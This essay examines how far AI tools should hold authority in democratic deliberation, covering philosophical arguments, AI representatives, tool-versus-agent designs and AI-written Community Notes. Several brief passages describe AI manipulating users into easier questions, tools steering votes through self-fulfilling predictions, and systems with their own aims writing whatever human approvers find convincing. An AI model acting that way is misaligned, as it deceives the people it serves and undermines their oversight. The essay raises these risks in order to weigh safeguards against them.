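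Raz also defended democracy on the grounds that it tends to produce sound decisions. If that is the whole case for democracy, a system that produced better decisions could replace it. In *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz argues that Raz's normal justification thesis does not explain what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

Even someone who cares only about results may have reason to keep people involved. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority is more reliable than its individual members if each member is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, which is better than a tool that is right 80% of the time. If all 101 follow the tool instead, the majority is also right only 80% of the time, and everyone is wrong whenever the tool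 is. A tool that is right 90% of the time is still better than the group, so this argument for independent voting holds only when the tool is less accurate than the independent majority.

Raz's theory is limited because, for some choices, deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, gives romance as an example. Much of the disagreement about AI authority is over whether the same is true of self-government. The value Lazar and Manuali place on participation suggests that it partly is. Self-government differs from romance, though, because a bad marriage mainly hurts the couple who chose it, while a bad housing policy also hurts people who voted against it.

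### Recognising an expert

Raz also holds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises his theory on the basis of this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Viehoff uses a related condition to argue that expertise normally can't justify political authority, even if some people do know best.

Obeying an expert is meant to make up for one's own poor judgement. That works only if people are better at recognising the expert than at answering the original question. Suppose a resident would answer 60% of moral questions correctly, while one adviser would answer 80% correctly and the others 40%. If the resident chooses the best adviser only half the time, the advice is right 60% of the time, which is no better than the resident's own judgement.

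People can usually judge a practical skill without having it. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. But people have to check an adviser's moral record with the same moral judgement that the adviser was supposed to improve on, so those with different values will trust different advisers. Political authority has to cover most of a community, and Viehoff thinks it very unlikely that people with diverse moral outlooks would agree on a single moral expert.

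AI tools have a much better claim to authority over facts than over values. If a tool forecasts demand for care homes, residents of all political views can compare its forecasts with what happened. If it decides whether care homes matter more than youth clubs, residents will judge its record by their own priorities and disagree about whether it is any good. They might still all follow the same tool because it is the council's official one. Viehoff grants that people may converge if they obey someone without considering that person's expertise, but he thinks this policy is very likely not worth adopting.

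He allows for a narrower kind of authority. If citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of an infectious disease, and the best way to do that is to obey the government's chief scientist, the scientist may have authority over them in that matter. An AI tool could have similar authority over the means once people have chosen the end, though choosing the means often involves values too. For example, the cheapest way to cut hospital infections might be to ban visitors.

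### Deferring blindly

The philosopher Cristina Lafont is concerned with whether citizens can see political decisions as their own. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) calls deference politically blind when people have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information and time to think. Someone who knows nothing about pension law can follow a trade union that shares their aims without deferring blindly. But people who follow an adviser only because it is likely to be correct are deferring blindly, because the correct decision may conflict with their values.

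Lafont argues that it matters whether people can see even a correct decision as their own, because they can obey it blindly but can't blindly adopt it as something they believe. For example, a decision to allow gene editing of human embryos might be right because gene editing is harmless, or because the benefits outweigh the risks. Each reason has different implications for a person's other beliefs, so someone who knows only that the decision is correct can't tell which of those beliefs to revise.

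Lafont adds that political decisions coerce people who have an equal right to make the law. The majority therefore owes them an answer to their actual objections, including bad ones. An AI tool that found the right policy without answering those objections would not meet that obligation.

Lafont holds human advisers to the same standard. Suppose a randomly selected citizens' panel recommends a policy that would otherwise have won 65% of the vote in a referendum. If voters with no opinion back it just because the panel did, it might win 80% and seem more popular than it is. The same could happen when a group ratifies an AI tool's proposal. A large majority would then show that people trust the tool, but it would be much weaker evidence that the proposal suits them.

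*Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (Goodin, 2020) objects that there are many reasonable ways of relying on others between those two extremes. Lafont agrees, and says she rejects only the blind extreme. But they disagree about consent. Goodin thinks people govern themselves if they jointly choose a decision rule and supply the views that go into it, even if they then accept whatever result it produces. Lafont replies that people who authorise a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can change their minds later. Her comparison is convincing for a general grant of power, but not for a panel that lets software choose its meeting dates for six months.

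When a tool sets a default, people may consent to it only by staying silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher A. John Simmons thinks silence counts as consent only if everyone understands that it does, knows how and when to object, and can object without great difficulty or serious consequences. A council policy that takes effect unless residents object within a week would often fail to meet these conditions, because many residents would never hear about it.

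### AI representatives

A wise, independent AI tool fails Lafont's definition, but oddly, one that only copies its user's political views meets it, because the user has good reason to expect its votes to match their own. This makes the definition relevant to AI representatives, which would learn each citizen's preferences and vote on their behalf.

Lazar and Manuali present the case for AI representatives before rejecting it. Elected politicians often represent their voters badly. An AI representative could follow one person's views much more closely and vote on every issue, which would provide some of the benefits of direct democracy without requiring more effort from citizens. Lazar and Manuali think the experiment is worth running.

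Their first objection is that someone still has to combine all the votes, and the losers may not accept the result. This is less serious than the problem with one central model. If AI representatives cast ordinary ballots and a simple majority wins, anyone can check the count, and people can check how their own representative voted. But they can't check whether their opponents' representatives voted as those opponents wanted.

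They also object that AI representatives treat preferences as fixed. Asking people again from time to time would help, but it wouldn't replace arguing with an opponent and coming to see their side. Political conflict also brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden. Some politicians make proposals that nobody could have predicted from what people already believed, and a system that only extrapolates from existing preferences would miss these.

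Finally, AI representatives may think more alike than the people they represent. In the example of 101 voters, the majority was more reliable than its members because their mistakes were independent. If all 101 representatives run on the same model and share its mistakes, a vote among them adds little. An accurate representative would avoid this problem by copying its user's mistakes as well, but then its judgement would be no better than the user's, and so would be no reason to give it authority.

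### Human experts are opaque too

Many of these objections seem to apply to people too. Citizens can't inspect a civil servant's mind, and few could check an epidemiologist's model. Human facilitators influence discussions in ways participants don't notice. If opacity is a reason to reject AI tools, it might also seem a reason to reject these people.

Lazar and Manuali give two reasons for trusting human officials more. One is that biases cancel out, which is no objection to a tool assumed to be unbiased. The other is accountability, which still matters but depends on the institution around the expert as well as on the expert. A minister can dismiss a civil servant, a court can overturn a decision, and voters can remove the minister. Lazar and Manuali's own idea of equality allows some people to hold executive power, as long as a procedure in which everyone has an equal say ultimately controls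 all political power.

An AI tool could in principle have delegated power on the same terms. Suppose a council lets software decide applications for parking permits, lets residents appeal to a person, and can withdraw the software at any time. The software's decisions would bind people until someone overturned them, which even the weak form of the view rules out. Yet if a junior official may decide the same applications on the same terms, it is hard to see why software may not. So the objections support denying tools final authority much better than they support barring them from making any decisions.

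Viehoff distinguishes an office from the person who holds it. SKAI's vote counts at Kazakhstan's wealth fund because the fund's rules give it a seat, and it would count just as much if a weaker model held that seat. Good judgement can be a reason to choose an office-holder without being the reason anyone has to obey the office. A council could therefore choose the most capable tool while keeping the power to limit or dismiss it.

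The comparison is more of a problem for the middle form, which keeps AI tools out of formal decisions even as advisers. Governments routinely take advice from human experts, and a council can reject bad advice from software just as it can from a consultant. Lazar and Manuali partly accept this by making an exception for summaries of public comments. The best remaining reason to treat software more strictly is that if every council uses the same model, there may be nobody with an independent view.

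### If models could explain themselves

Some of these objections would no longer apply if developers could show exactly how a model reached each result. Auditors could then verify that it treated every comment equally and that nobody had tampered with it. The losers would have a stronger reason to accept the result, but only if they could follow the explanation. Otherwise they would have to trust a specialist instead of the tool. A majority vote sets a high standard for clarity, because almost everyone understands it and knows that others do too.

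Explanations would do less to answer the other objections. They could show how a tool weighed care homes against youth clubs, but not why residents with different priorities should accept that balance, so Estlund's and Viehoff's objections would remain. People who left decisions to the tool would still miss the chance to take part and to change one another's minds. The tool would be no more liable for its mistakes, though a clear record might make it easier to identify which human was responsible.

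Lafont's objection would change the most. If a tool gave reasons that people could assess and compare with their other beliefs, they could accept its decision as their own. But the tool would then have persuaded them, as any adviser might, and wouldn't need authority over them. It would need authority only over people who understood its reasons and still disagreed, and the explanation alone wouldn't oblige those people to obey.

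## Should the tools be less capable, or only have less authority?

A council that keeps the final decision still has to choose how capable a tool to use. It could buy the most capable model and treat everything it writes as a suggestion. Or it could use a simpler tool, so that staff and residents can check what it does. The strong form of the view favours the simpler tool, but the proposals that lean towards it limit quite different things.

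### Keeping generative AI out of the decision

The most severe proposal comes from *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process* (Parent, 2026), which argues that generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, should have no direct part in making decisions. Companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot check what data a model was trained on. Parent also doubts that a human reviewer can make up for this, because verifying a model's claims takes as much time and effort as researching the question.

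That is too strong as a general rule. A reader can follow a reference much faster than they could find the source themselves. It is closer to the truth for a summary of a consultation, because a reader can be sure that nothing is missing only by reading everything.

The ban would apply to both strong and weak models. Parent thinks even a perfect automated consensus would fail, because people come to trust shared rules by helping to make them. So the proposal limits the tool's role more than its capability, and generative AI could still do plenty outside the decision. Parent wants the public to build a shared map of questions, proposals and arguments. AI could translate technical entries into everyday language. If a resident's contribution was ambiguous, it could suggest several readings and ask the resident to commit to one. It could also flag decisions that seem to contradict each other,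 so that people can discuss them.

Such maps have worked in medium-sized groups when one person drew the map while the group talked. They worked less well when participants did the mapping themselves in their own time, partly because some ignored the conventions and others filled the map with side issues. A map for a whole city would also be too big to read, so someone would have to choose which parts to show or write a formula to select them. Parent admits that this could bring back hidden bias, and wants the public to be able to inspect and debate the formulas.

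### Simple algorithms

Grossi's preference for simple, replicable algorithms limits capability more directly. He argues that if nobody can in practice repeat a computation, nobody can justify its result to the platform's users. He estimates that an LLM's output depends on trillions of internal numbers, and he thinks this makes it impractical to repeat the computation, even for someone who knows the random settings the model used.

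Someone with a copy of the model could run it again, but that would only confirm the output. A critic who has a simple formula can work out what is wrong with it, as Grossi does with Polis. Polis maps opinion by reducing each participant's votes on all the statements to a point on a flat picture, then sorts people into groups around central points. Grossi notes that the standard method for drawing the picture is not well suited to yes-or-no votes. The grouping method minimises the total distance between people and the centres of their groups, so a few people may end up in a group whose centre is far from their views. Researchers have developed fairer ways to form the groups.

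Simple algorithms can also treat people unfairly, but a critic can use the formula to find out. Few residents could do this, but it might be enough for one statistician who distrusts the council to do it and publish the result.

However, these algorithms can work from votes alone and ignore what people wrote, so a council that insists on them may learn how many residents oppose a plan but not why. Grossi, who makes an exception for frequent, low-stakes decisions, also thinks LLMs could be extremely useful for translating between participants who speak different languages. Translation in a public debate isn't always low-stakes, and nobody can repeat the LLM's computation, but anyone who speaks both languages can catch a mistake.

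### Models trained for one task

An operator could instead use a model that does only one thing. A model that can only score draft statements, for example, can't argue with participants. Developers often make single-task models by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model on examples of the task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists narrow training as one way to make AI safer, because a system that knows about only one field has less scope for harmful plans.

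A narrow model is not necessarily worse at its job. The Habermas Machine's small ranking model beat the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the simulated election that used the small model's predictions did more than any other part of the machine to produce statements that groups endorsed.

Specialised models still outperform general ones on some tasks. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a small model's scores for summaries correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.48, but the best general model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored 0.83 out of 1 at sorting political texts into categories, while DeepSeek V3.2, about 6,200 times as large, scored 0.67. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well models judge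 what an individual user would prefer and found that larger models were not reliably better. The best frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area.

The newest comparison is less favourable. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, fine-tuned a model on more than 12 million published survey results, each showing how one group answered one question. The model and two of Anthropic's general models then predicted groups' answers in later surveys. The error in the table is the share of predicted answers that would have to change to match the real result. The two rows use different questions, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

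| Test | Specialised model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of a kind used in training | 6.1% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| New questions | 4.7% | 3.7% | 3.3% |

The specialised model only ties with the general ones on familiar surveys, and it loses to them on new questions. Imam's company sells the specialised model, so it had no commercial reason to favour the general ones. The test does not directly overturn the 2024 result, because it was about groups, whereas the Habermas Machine predicts what individuals will prefer. But a consultation usually asks something new, and a general model may now be the better predictor in that case unless the operator can first collect training data on similar questions.

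Imam also tried a safeguard on an earlier version of the model. The system used the real answers to half of a survey's questions to learn when its predictions helped. When they didn't, it used a reference figure instead, normally the national result. On a transport survey where the predictions did not help, it used the reference figure 98% of the time. A narrow tool can be useful partly because it leaves alone the cases it can't handle, but this safeguard only works if some real answers are available.

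Narrow training doesn't make a model fair either. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested six small models fine-tuned on people's choices between policies. All six predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and did better for people with a college education than for those without one.

### Advisers without goals

Designers can also leave a tool's knowledge alone and take away its goals. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but never try to bring anything about. They argue that an AI agent needs intelligence, goals and a range of possible actions, and that removing any one of these would prevent most of the ways people could lose control of it. Scientist AI would have no goals and could only answer questions with probabilities, but the design would not limit its intelligence.

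The system would generate competing theories of how the world works, give more weight to those that are simple and fit the evidence, and average their predictions. Suppose a council asks whether closing a day centre would raise hospital admissions. One theory, with a weight of 60%, gives an 80% chance, and another, with a weight of 40%, gives a 10% chance. The weighted average is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10%, or 52%. A conventional model might rely on the first theory alone and report 80%, which would be overconfident.

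Even a tool that only makes predictions can change the result of a vote. Suppose that on a panel of 100 people, 48 favour plan A, 42 favour plan B, and ten will vote for whichever plan the tool says will win. If it predicts A, A wins by 58 to 42, and if it predicts B, B wins by 52 to 48. Either prediction would come true, so rewarding the tool for accuracy does not determine which one it makes.

Bengio and colleagues, who mention elections as an example of this problem, suggest asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no effect on the world. The only answer is that A leads by 48 to 42 among people who have made up their minds, so the tool can no longer pick the winner. But if the council publishes that answer before the vote, the ten undecided people will still hear it and choose A. Bengio and colleagues therefore also propose withholding predictions that might influence an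 election.

The Scientist AI was a research plan, and the methods behind it had so far worked only on theories short enough for a fairly small model to write. It would also suit some advisory roles better than others. It could estimate how likely each participant is to endorse a draft, but a mediator that searches for the most popular draft has a goal as Bengio and colleagues define it, because it prefers one outcome to another. If a council connected the Scientist AI to software that kept searching for popular drafts, the combined system would have a goal even though the Scientist AI alone did not.

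### Tools and agents

The idea of a capable system that only advises is older than LLMs. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky's example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no goal.

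Under this proposal, a tool can be as capable as its developers like, because a person decides what to do with its answer. If someone asked it to prevent human suffering and it suggested killing everyone, that person would refuse. This protection depends on the person understanding the plan. A driver can see the whole route on a map, but a plan to reorganise a city's care services may have thousands of effects, and the tool has to choose which ones to mention.

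The writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that users and markets will reward tools that become agents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) restates the argument and repeats an example from finance. Few people want excellent advice about which share to hold for a few microseconds, but many would want a machine that made them money. Where speed matters, a tool that waits for human approval loses to a system that doesn't. Gwern also warns that a system limited to answering questions might manipulate its users, for example into asking easier questions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and treats a question-answering system as already an agent, with text as its actions.

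Developers have incentives both for and against making the tools more capable. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that many useful tasks seem to need planning and an understanding of the wider situation, and that building an agent may be the most efficient way to do a job even when other designs are possible. But those abilities might also give people moral duties towards the system, which could deter some developers.

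Competition puts less pressure on public deliberation than on finance, because a council that spends an extra week reading a summary doesn't lose its residents to a faster council. The pressure comes from workload instead. A busy council officer could save work by approving the tool's output unread, and the tool would then decide the result much as an agent would, without any change to the software.

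Changing the software is also easy. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and having another program carry out its answers. So Karnofsky's distinction describes how people use a system as much as how they build it, and an operator who buys a tool can't be certain it will remain one.

### Checking a thousand opinions

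Somebody has to be able to tell whether a tool's output is right, whatever its design. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that it is already hard to evaluate a statement based on 1,000 opinions, or even to know whether the AI invented some of the opinions. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to find.

Suppose one tool misrepresents 100 of the 1,000 opinions and a better one misrepresents five. Someone who compares 30 random opinions with the summary has a 96% chance of finding at least one of the weaker tool's mistakes, but only a 14% chance with the better tool. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, they would have to read about 450 opinions.

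The better tool is still preferable if its five mistakes are unrelated. The mistakes are more worrying if all five involve opinions from the only wheelchair users who replied. A random check would probably miss the problem, and the summary's accuracy on everything else would make people trust it more.

The Habermas Machine's developers discuss two remedies, one of which is to give the human checker AI help. They cite research in which AI-written criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries. This remedy uses more capability, not less, and the checker then has to decide how far to trust the AI critic.

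The other proposed remedy is to divide the work into pieces that people can check unaided. If 1,000 residents sat at 100 virtual tables of ten, the machine would write a statement for each table, then merge the statements ten at a time until one remained. It would write 111 statements in all, each based on only ten texts.

This would let a resident follow the whole path from the opinions at their own table to the final statement by reading about 4,600 words, if opinions and statements were as long as in the 2024 experiments. The full set of opinions could run to 200,000 words.

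The residents might check everything between them, even though no single resident would. People know what they wrote, so they can easily see whether their table's statement leaves it out. If each resident had a 20% chance of checking their table's statement, about 11 of the 100 statements would go unchecked. The later stages would be safer, since 100 people have a stake in each cluster's statement and all 1,000 have a stake in the last one.

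A process can pass inspection at every stage and still give the wrong overall result. Suppose each statement takes the majority position of the ten texts it is based on. A position could then win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. Random seating makes this extremely unlikely, but an operator could cause it accidentally by seating people by neighbourhood, or deliberately if they knew people's opinions. Reporting the number of supporters alongside each statement would expose the problem.

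*Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) offers some theoretical support for working in small groups. In its mathematical model, small groups deliberate and a rule then combines their conclusions, which can lead to better choices than voting without deliberation. However, the result depends on people deliberating with each other, and users of the Habermas Machine never meet.

The best batch size is also uncertain. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the summaries' scores rose as the number of opinions grew from ten to about 100, then levelled off. By that measure, batches of 100 would lose little quality, while batches of ten might lose some but would be easier to check.

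### The case against weak tools

Weaker models can make worse summaries, and a careless summary can do the most harm to people with unusual views. Among the 18 models in that study, the smallest came last, with an overall score of 0.55 out of 1. A model from the same family with about 50 times as many parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, scored 0.61. But larger models did not always score higher. GPT-5 Mini came first, just ahead of the full GPT-5, and one very small model narrowly beat two much larger ones from DeepSeek. Even the best models underrepresented people who thought their views were unusual, so choosing a stronger model would not be enough to protect them. But a cap strict enough to allow only the weakest models would probably make things worse.

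A weak tool may also be easier to manipulate. The Habermas Machine relies on people stating their real opinions, and its developers warn that participants who use it repeatedly might learn to get their way by misstating them. Bengio and colleagues say that an AI system guarding another must be at least as capable as the one it guards. Similarly, if a lobby group used the latest model to write hundreds of consultation comments in different voices, a council with a much older model might not notice that they had a common source.

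A weakness of simple rules is that anyone can work out in advance how to exploit them. Under the simplest bridging rule, for example, a statement's score is its level of support in the group that likes it least, so any group can give a statement a low score by voting against it together, whatever its members really think. But the rule's simplicity also makes it easier for other people to notice when a group has done this.

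A strict limit on the official tool could also increase the influence of AI that nobody running the process can inspect. A panel member who wants a fuller answer can easily ask a private chatbot on their phone, though nothing in Camden's results suggests that the residents who ignored KnowMore, the council's restricted assistant, did so. The council can publish the instructions it gives its own assistant, but it cannot see what a private chatbot tells people. Those who pay for a better chatbot may also come to the meeting better prepared.

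A small model can still have a lot of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues made one as persuasive as a much larger commercial model, so an operator who capped the size of its model could easily fail to protect participants from persuasion.

### What limits on authority leave out

Limiting an AI assistant's authority lets people reject a bad proposal when they vote, provided they recognise it as bad. It does much less to protect them from an assistant that changes their minds beforehand, because they will then vote freely for what they now believe. To reduce that danger, an operator has to limit what the assistant can do in conversation, for instance by letting it quote documents but not argue for a side.

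Ratification also fails to catch mistakes that nobody can see. A group may approve a summary of 1,000 opinions in good faith without knowing that it omits a warning from five people. Limiting the size of each task is useful here, because the tool can be as capable as the operator likes as long as it works in pieces small enough for people to check.

If a system had aims of its own, requiring human approval could make matters worse, because the system would have a reason to write whatever the approvers found convincing. Nobody has shown that a deliberation tool does this. If one did, a human vote would be weak protection, and removing the system's goals, as Bengio and colleagues propose, would address the cause.

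None of these limits requires a model that knows less or writes worse, so a general cap on capability is hard to justify, given the drawbacks of weak tools. Grossi's case for simplicity is most convincing for the step that determines who wins, because the losers need to be able to repeat the calculation. A council could draft a statement for each table of ten with the best available model, and count the votes with a formula that anyone can rerun.

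## Which design rules leave the decision with the participants?

An operator can use a very capable model and still keep the decision with the participants by setting rules for the process. For example, the rules might have participants write down their views before they see any AI output, or vote on the final text. Each rule prevents some forms of hidden control but not others, and each takes up someone's time.

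Enríquez and colleagues offer four principles for designing such rules. AI should preserve people's agency and autonomy, encourage mutual respect, promote equality and inclusiveness, and augment active citizenship rather than replace it. They leave out transparency because an operator could publish exactly how a manipulative tool works and still manipulate people with it. They also suggest that people validate what AI writes, choose from several options instead of getting one recommendation, and get AI help only when they ask for it. The process should also take enough effort that nobody can simply click through to an AI-generated conclusion. Their position paper argues for these safeguards but doesn't test them.

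### Stating views first

If people write down what they think before they see any AI output, the operator has a record of their views from before the tool could influence them. Some assemblies in Japan do this, according to *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* by DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies. After an expert has spoken and answered questions, each member works alone with a tool called Cartographer, which prompts them to write what they think and what they don't yet understand. Their answers appear on a screen at each table before the discussion starts, which makes it harder for the most confident people to dominate.

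This rule takes little of each person's time, though five minutes each for Camden's 1,200 residents would add up to 100 hours. It protects people from a biased writing assistant, as long as they write their first answer without one. But the questions can also influence them. Shutaro Aoyama, one of Cartographer's developers, warns that the order of questions and the wording of summaries shape what people think, and calls the danger "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience). Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's positions became less extreme when an LLM only asked them to spell out arguments and gave them no new information. That may be a good result, but it suggests that a blank box is more neutral than a chatbot.

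People can still defer later after writing down their own answer. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, yet they often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Recording first answers is mainly useful because somebody can then count how many people change their minds. If support for a plan fell from 60% to 40% after residents read an AI briefing, the council would know which document to examine.

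### Checking and correcting the tool's account

If every line of a summary links to the comments behind it, participants can catch invented claims and changes of meaning. Links don't reveal omitted comments, but an operator could partly solve this by listing the comments that no line cites. If 50 of 1,000 comments were uncited, one person could read them in about eight minutes. But a tool might link a comment to a line that misstates it, so participants would still need to look up their own comments.

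When a tool predicts people's votes, participants could have the right to correct its predictions. To save time, the tool might ask them to check only the predictions that could change the winner, but that would also show them where a false answer would help their side.

Dembrane, a Dutch company, asks participants to check an AI analysis of their conversations while they are still in the room. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes the process. Participants scan a QR code and record their small-group conversations on their own phones. The software transcribes the recordings and identifies themes. Participants can then challenge and refine its account and point out anything it missed.

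A 40-person citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, used Dembrane in seven languages. DemocracyNext reports that each member got an end-of-day summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed first. The company claims almost 3,000 projects in two years, which shows that organisers want the tool but not that the checking works. Better evidence would be how often participants change the analysis and whether they would notice a planted error. Consultation Guru points out that even a perfect analysis can't make the participants more representative of everyone the decision affects.

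### Opting out

The right to opt out is useful only if there is a real alternative. A council could promise that staff will read the answers of anyone who doesn't want AI to process them. If this applied to 5% of Camden's 2,235 answers, staff would need about 20 minutes to read them at ten seconds each. For 5% of 100,000 answers, they would need about 14 hours.

This rule protects people from having a tool speak for them, but not from its effect on everyone else. A resident who opts out is still subject to a decision based on AI summaries of the other answers. If AI help is available only on request, as Enríquez and colleagues prefer, it will influence fewer people but also benefit fewer.

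### Community Notes

Under four other rules, participants can add and reject options, participants must ratify the text, several independent tools do the same task, and the operator must publish its prompts and models. The social network X has tried a version of each in Community Notes, its system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

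Since September 2025, AI tools have also been able to write notes, but only people can rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025), a team that included X staff, explained the reasoning in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argued that people trust the system because of who evaluates the notes, so it matters less who drafts them.

Simply counting the ratings would give control to whichever political camp had more raters. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the programme's original name, describe a formula that avoids this. It predicts how a particular person will rate a particular note:

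v = m + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- v is the predicted rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful.
- m is how favourably people rate notes in general.
- i_u is how generous this rater, or user, tends to be.
- i_n is how helpful the note is once the formula has accounted for everything else.
- f_u is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and f_n is the note's position on the same scale. Their product is positive if the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative if they lean opposite ways.

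Suppose m is 0.4 and a slightly generous rater has an i_u of 0.1. The note has an i_n of 0.3 and an f_n of 0.2, so it leans a little to one side. If the rater leans the same way, with an f_u of 0.5, the predicted rating is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.9. For an equally generous rater on the other side, with an f_u of −0.5, the predicted rating is 0.7.

The software searches for the values that best reproduce the ratings people have given. The scale it finds corresponds closely to left and right, although it receives no information about anyone's politics. It then uses i_n alone as the note's score. In 2022, the programme displayed notes that scored at least 0.40 and rejected those that scored −0.08 or less. Notes in between needed more ratings.

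Suppose 40 left-leaning raters (f_u = −1) and 10 right-leaning raters (f_u = 1) rate two notes. All the raters are of average generosity, so i_u is 0, and m is still 0.4.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Overall approval | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 40 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note B | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.4 |

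The notes are equally popular, but only note B reaches 0.40. The formula attributes most of note A's support to its political slant, so note A scores only 0.1. The real calculation also penalises large values, and in 2022 it penalised i_n five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms. The software therefore attributes as much of a note's support as it can to viewpoint before it raises the note's score.

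Wojcik and colleagues tested the formula against an older rule that required 84% of ratings to be favourable. In a survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen by the formula were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the older rule, the reduction was 22%. The team used this survey to choose between formulas, so the 41% figure may overstate the effect of the one they chose. In a later survey, the reduction for that formula was 26%.

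### How AI-written notes have fared

In less than a year, AI writers came to produce most of the notes that people see on X. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI writers wrote 13.9% of displayed notes between September 2025 and March 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3%, according to the news site Indicator. In June, the Community Writer, which X's own Community Notes team built, wrote 52% by itself (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). By September 2026, X was displaying 86% more new notes a day than before AI writers started.

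Whether X displays AI notes more often than human ones depends on which posts are compared. R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. But AI tools could write only about posts users had already flagged, whereas people can write about any post, including ones few others will see. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, avoided this problem by comparing their own AI writer's 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

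The AI notes had a disadvantage too, because the tool had to wait for people to flag a post. The human note usually came first and got more ratings, and the formula tends to give lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. AI notes were also at least as acceptable as human notes to raters on each side. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings were higher by about 0.1 among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only by about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

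### What the raters control

Ratification gives raters a real veto. In June 2026, X displayed only about one in ten of the Community Writer's notes. But software had made most of the choices before anyone voted. The largest feed supplied about 683,000 candidate posts in four weeks, and one model discarded 83% of them because it predicted they would never get a displayed note. The Community Writer then drafted notes on about 77,000 posts. Other models, which predict whether raters will approve a note, let through notes on only 9,000 of those posts, and X displayed notes on 946.

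After people start to vote, another model checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. This saves a lot of effort and helps explain how the Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of ratings. But the model can also delete a note that others might have liked, based on a few early ratings and a prediction.

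The right to add options limits the damage when the software overlooks a post or deletes a good note, because any human writer can still propose one. In June, 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal, so people were still writing notes for many posts that the tools missed.

Raters can also reject every option by saying that a post doesn't need a note. R Street Institute found that raters gave this reason in 50.6% of their unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some of the rejected AI notes were careful fact-checks of jokes. A group that has to rank four AI drafts and can't reject them all has no way to correct this kind of mistake.

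In February 2026, X began to let raters suggest changes to AI-written drafts of Community Notes, but the model decides which suggestions to include in the next version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions from the first three months. Feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when somebody challenged the draft's main claim. The model often accepted factual corrections but rarely accepted subjective judgements about whether a post needed a note or broke the rules. X displayed these notes less often than those written by people or AI alone, mainly because too few people took part. The notes also tended to cover posts that attracted no other notes, so some of the gap may be because those cases were harder or less visible.

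Human ratification has weaknesses that have nothing to do with AI. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Shadow of Ezra, a channel on the messaging app Telegram, asked its more than 160,000 followers to rate an accurate note as unhelpful. The note lost its "helpful" status about a day after it was proposed. The timing doesn't prove the campaign caused this, but the magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another.

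### Several tools and published prompts

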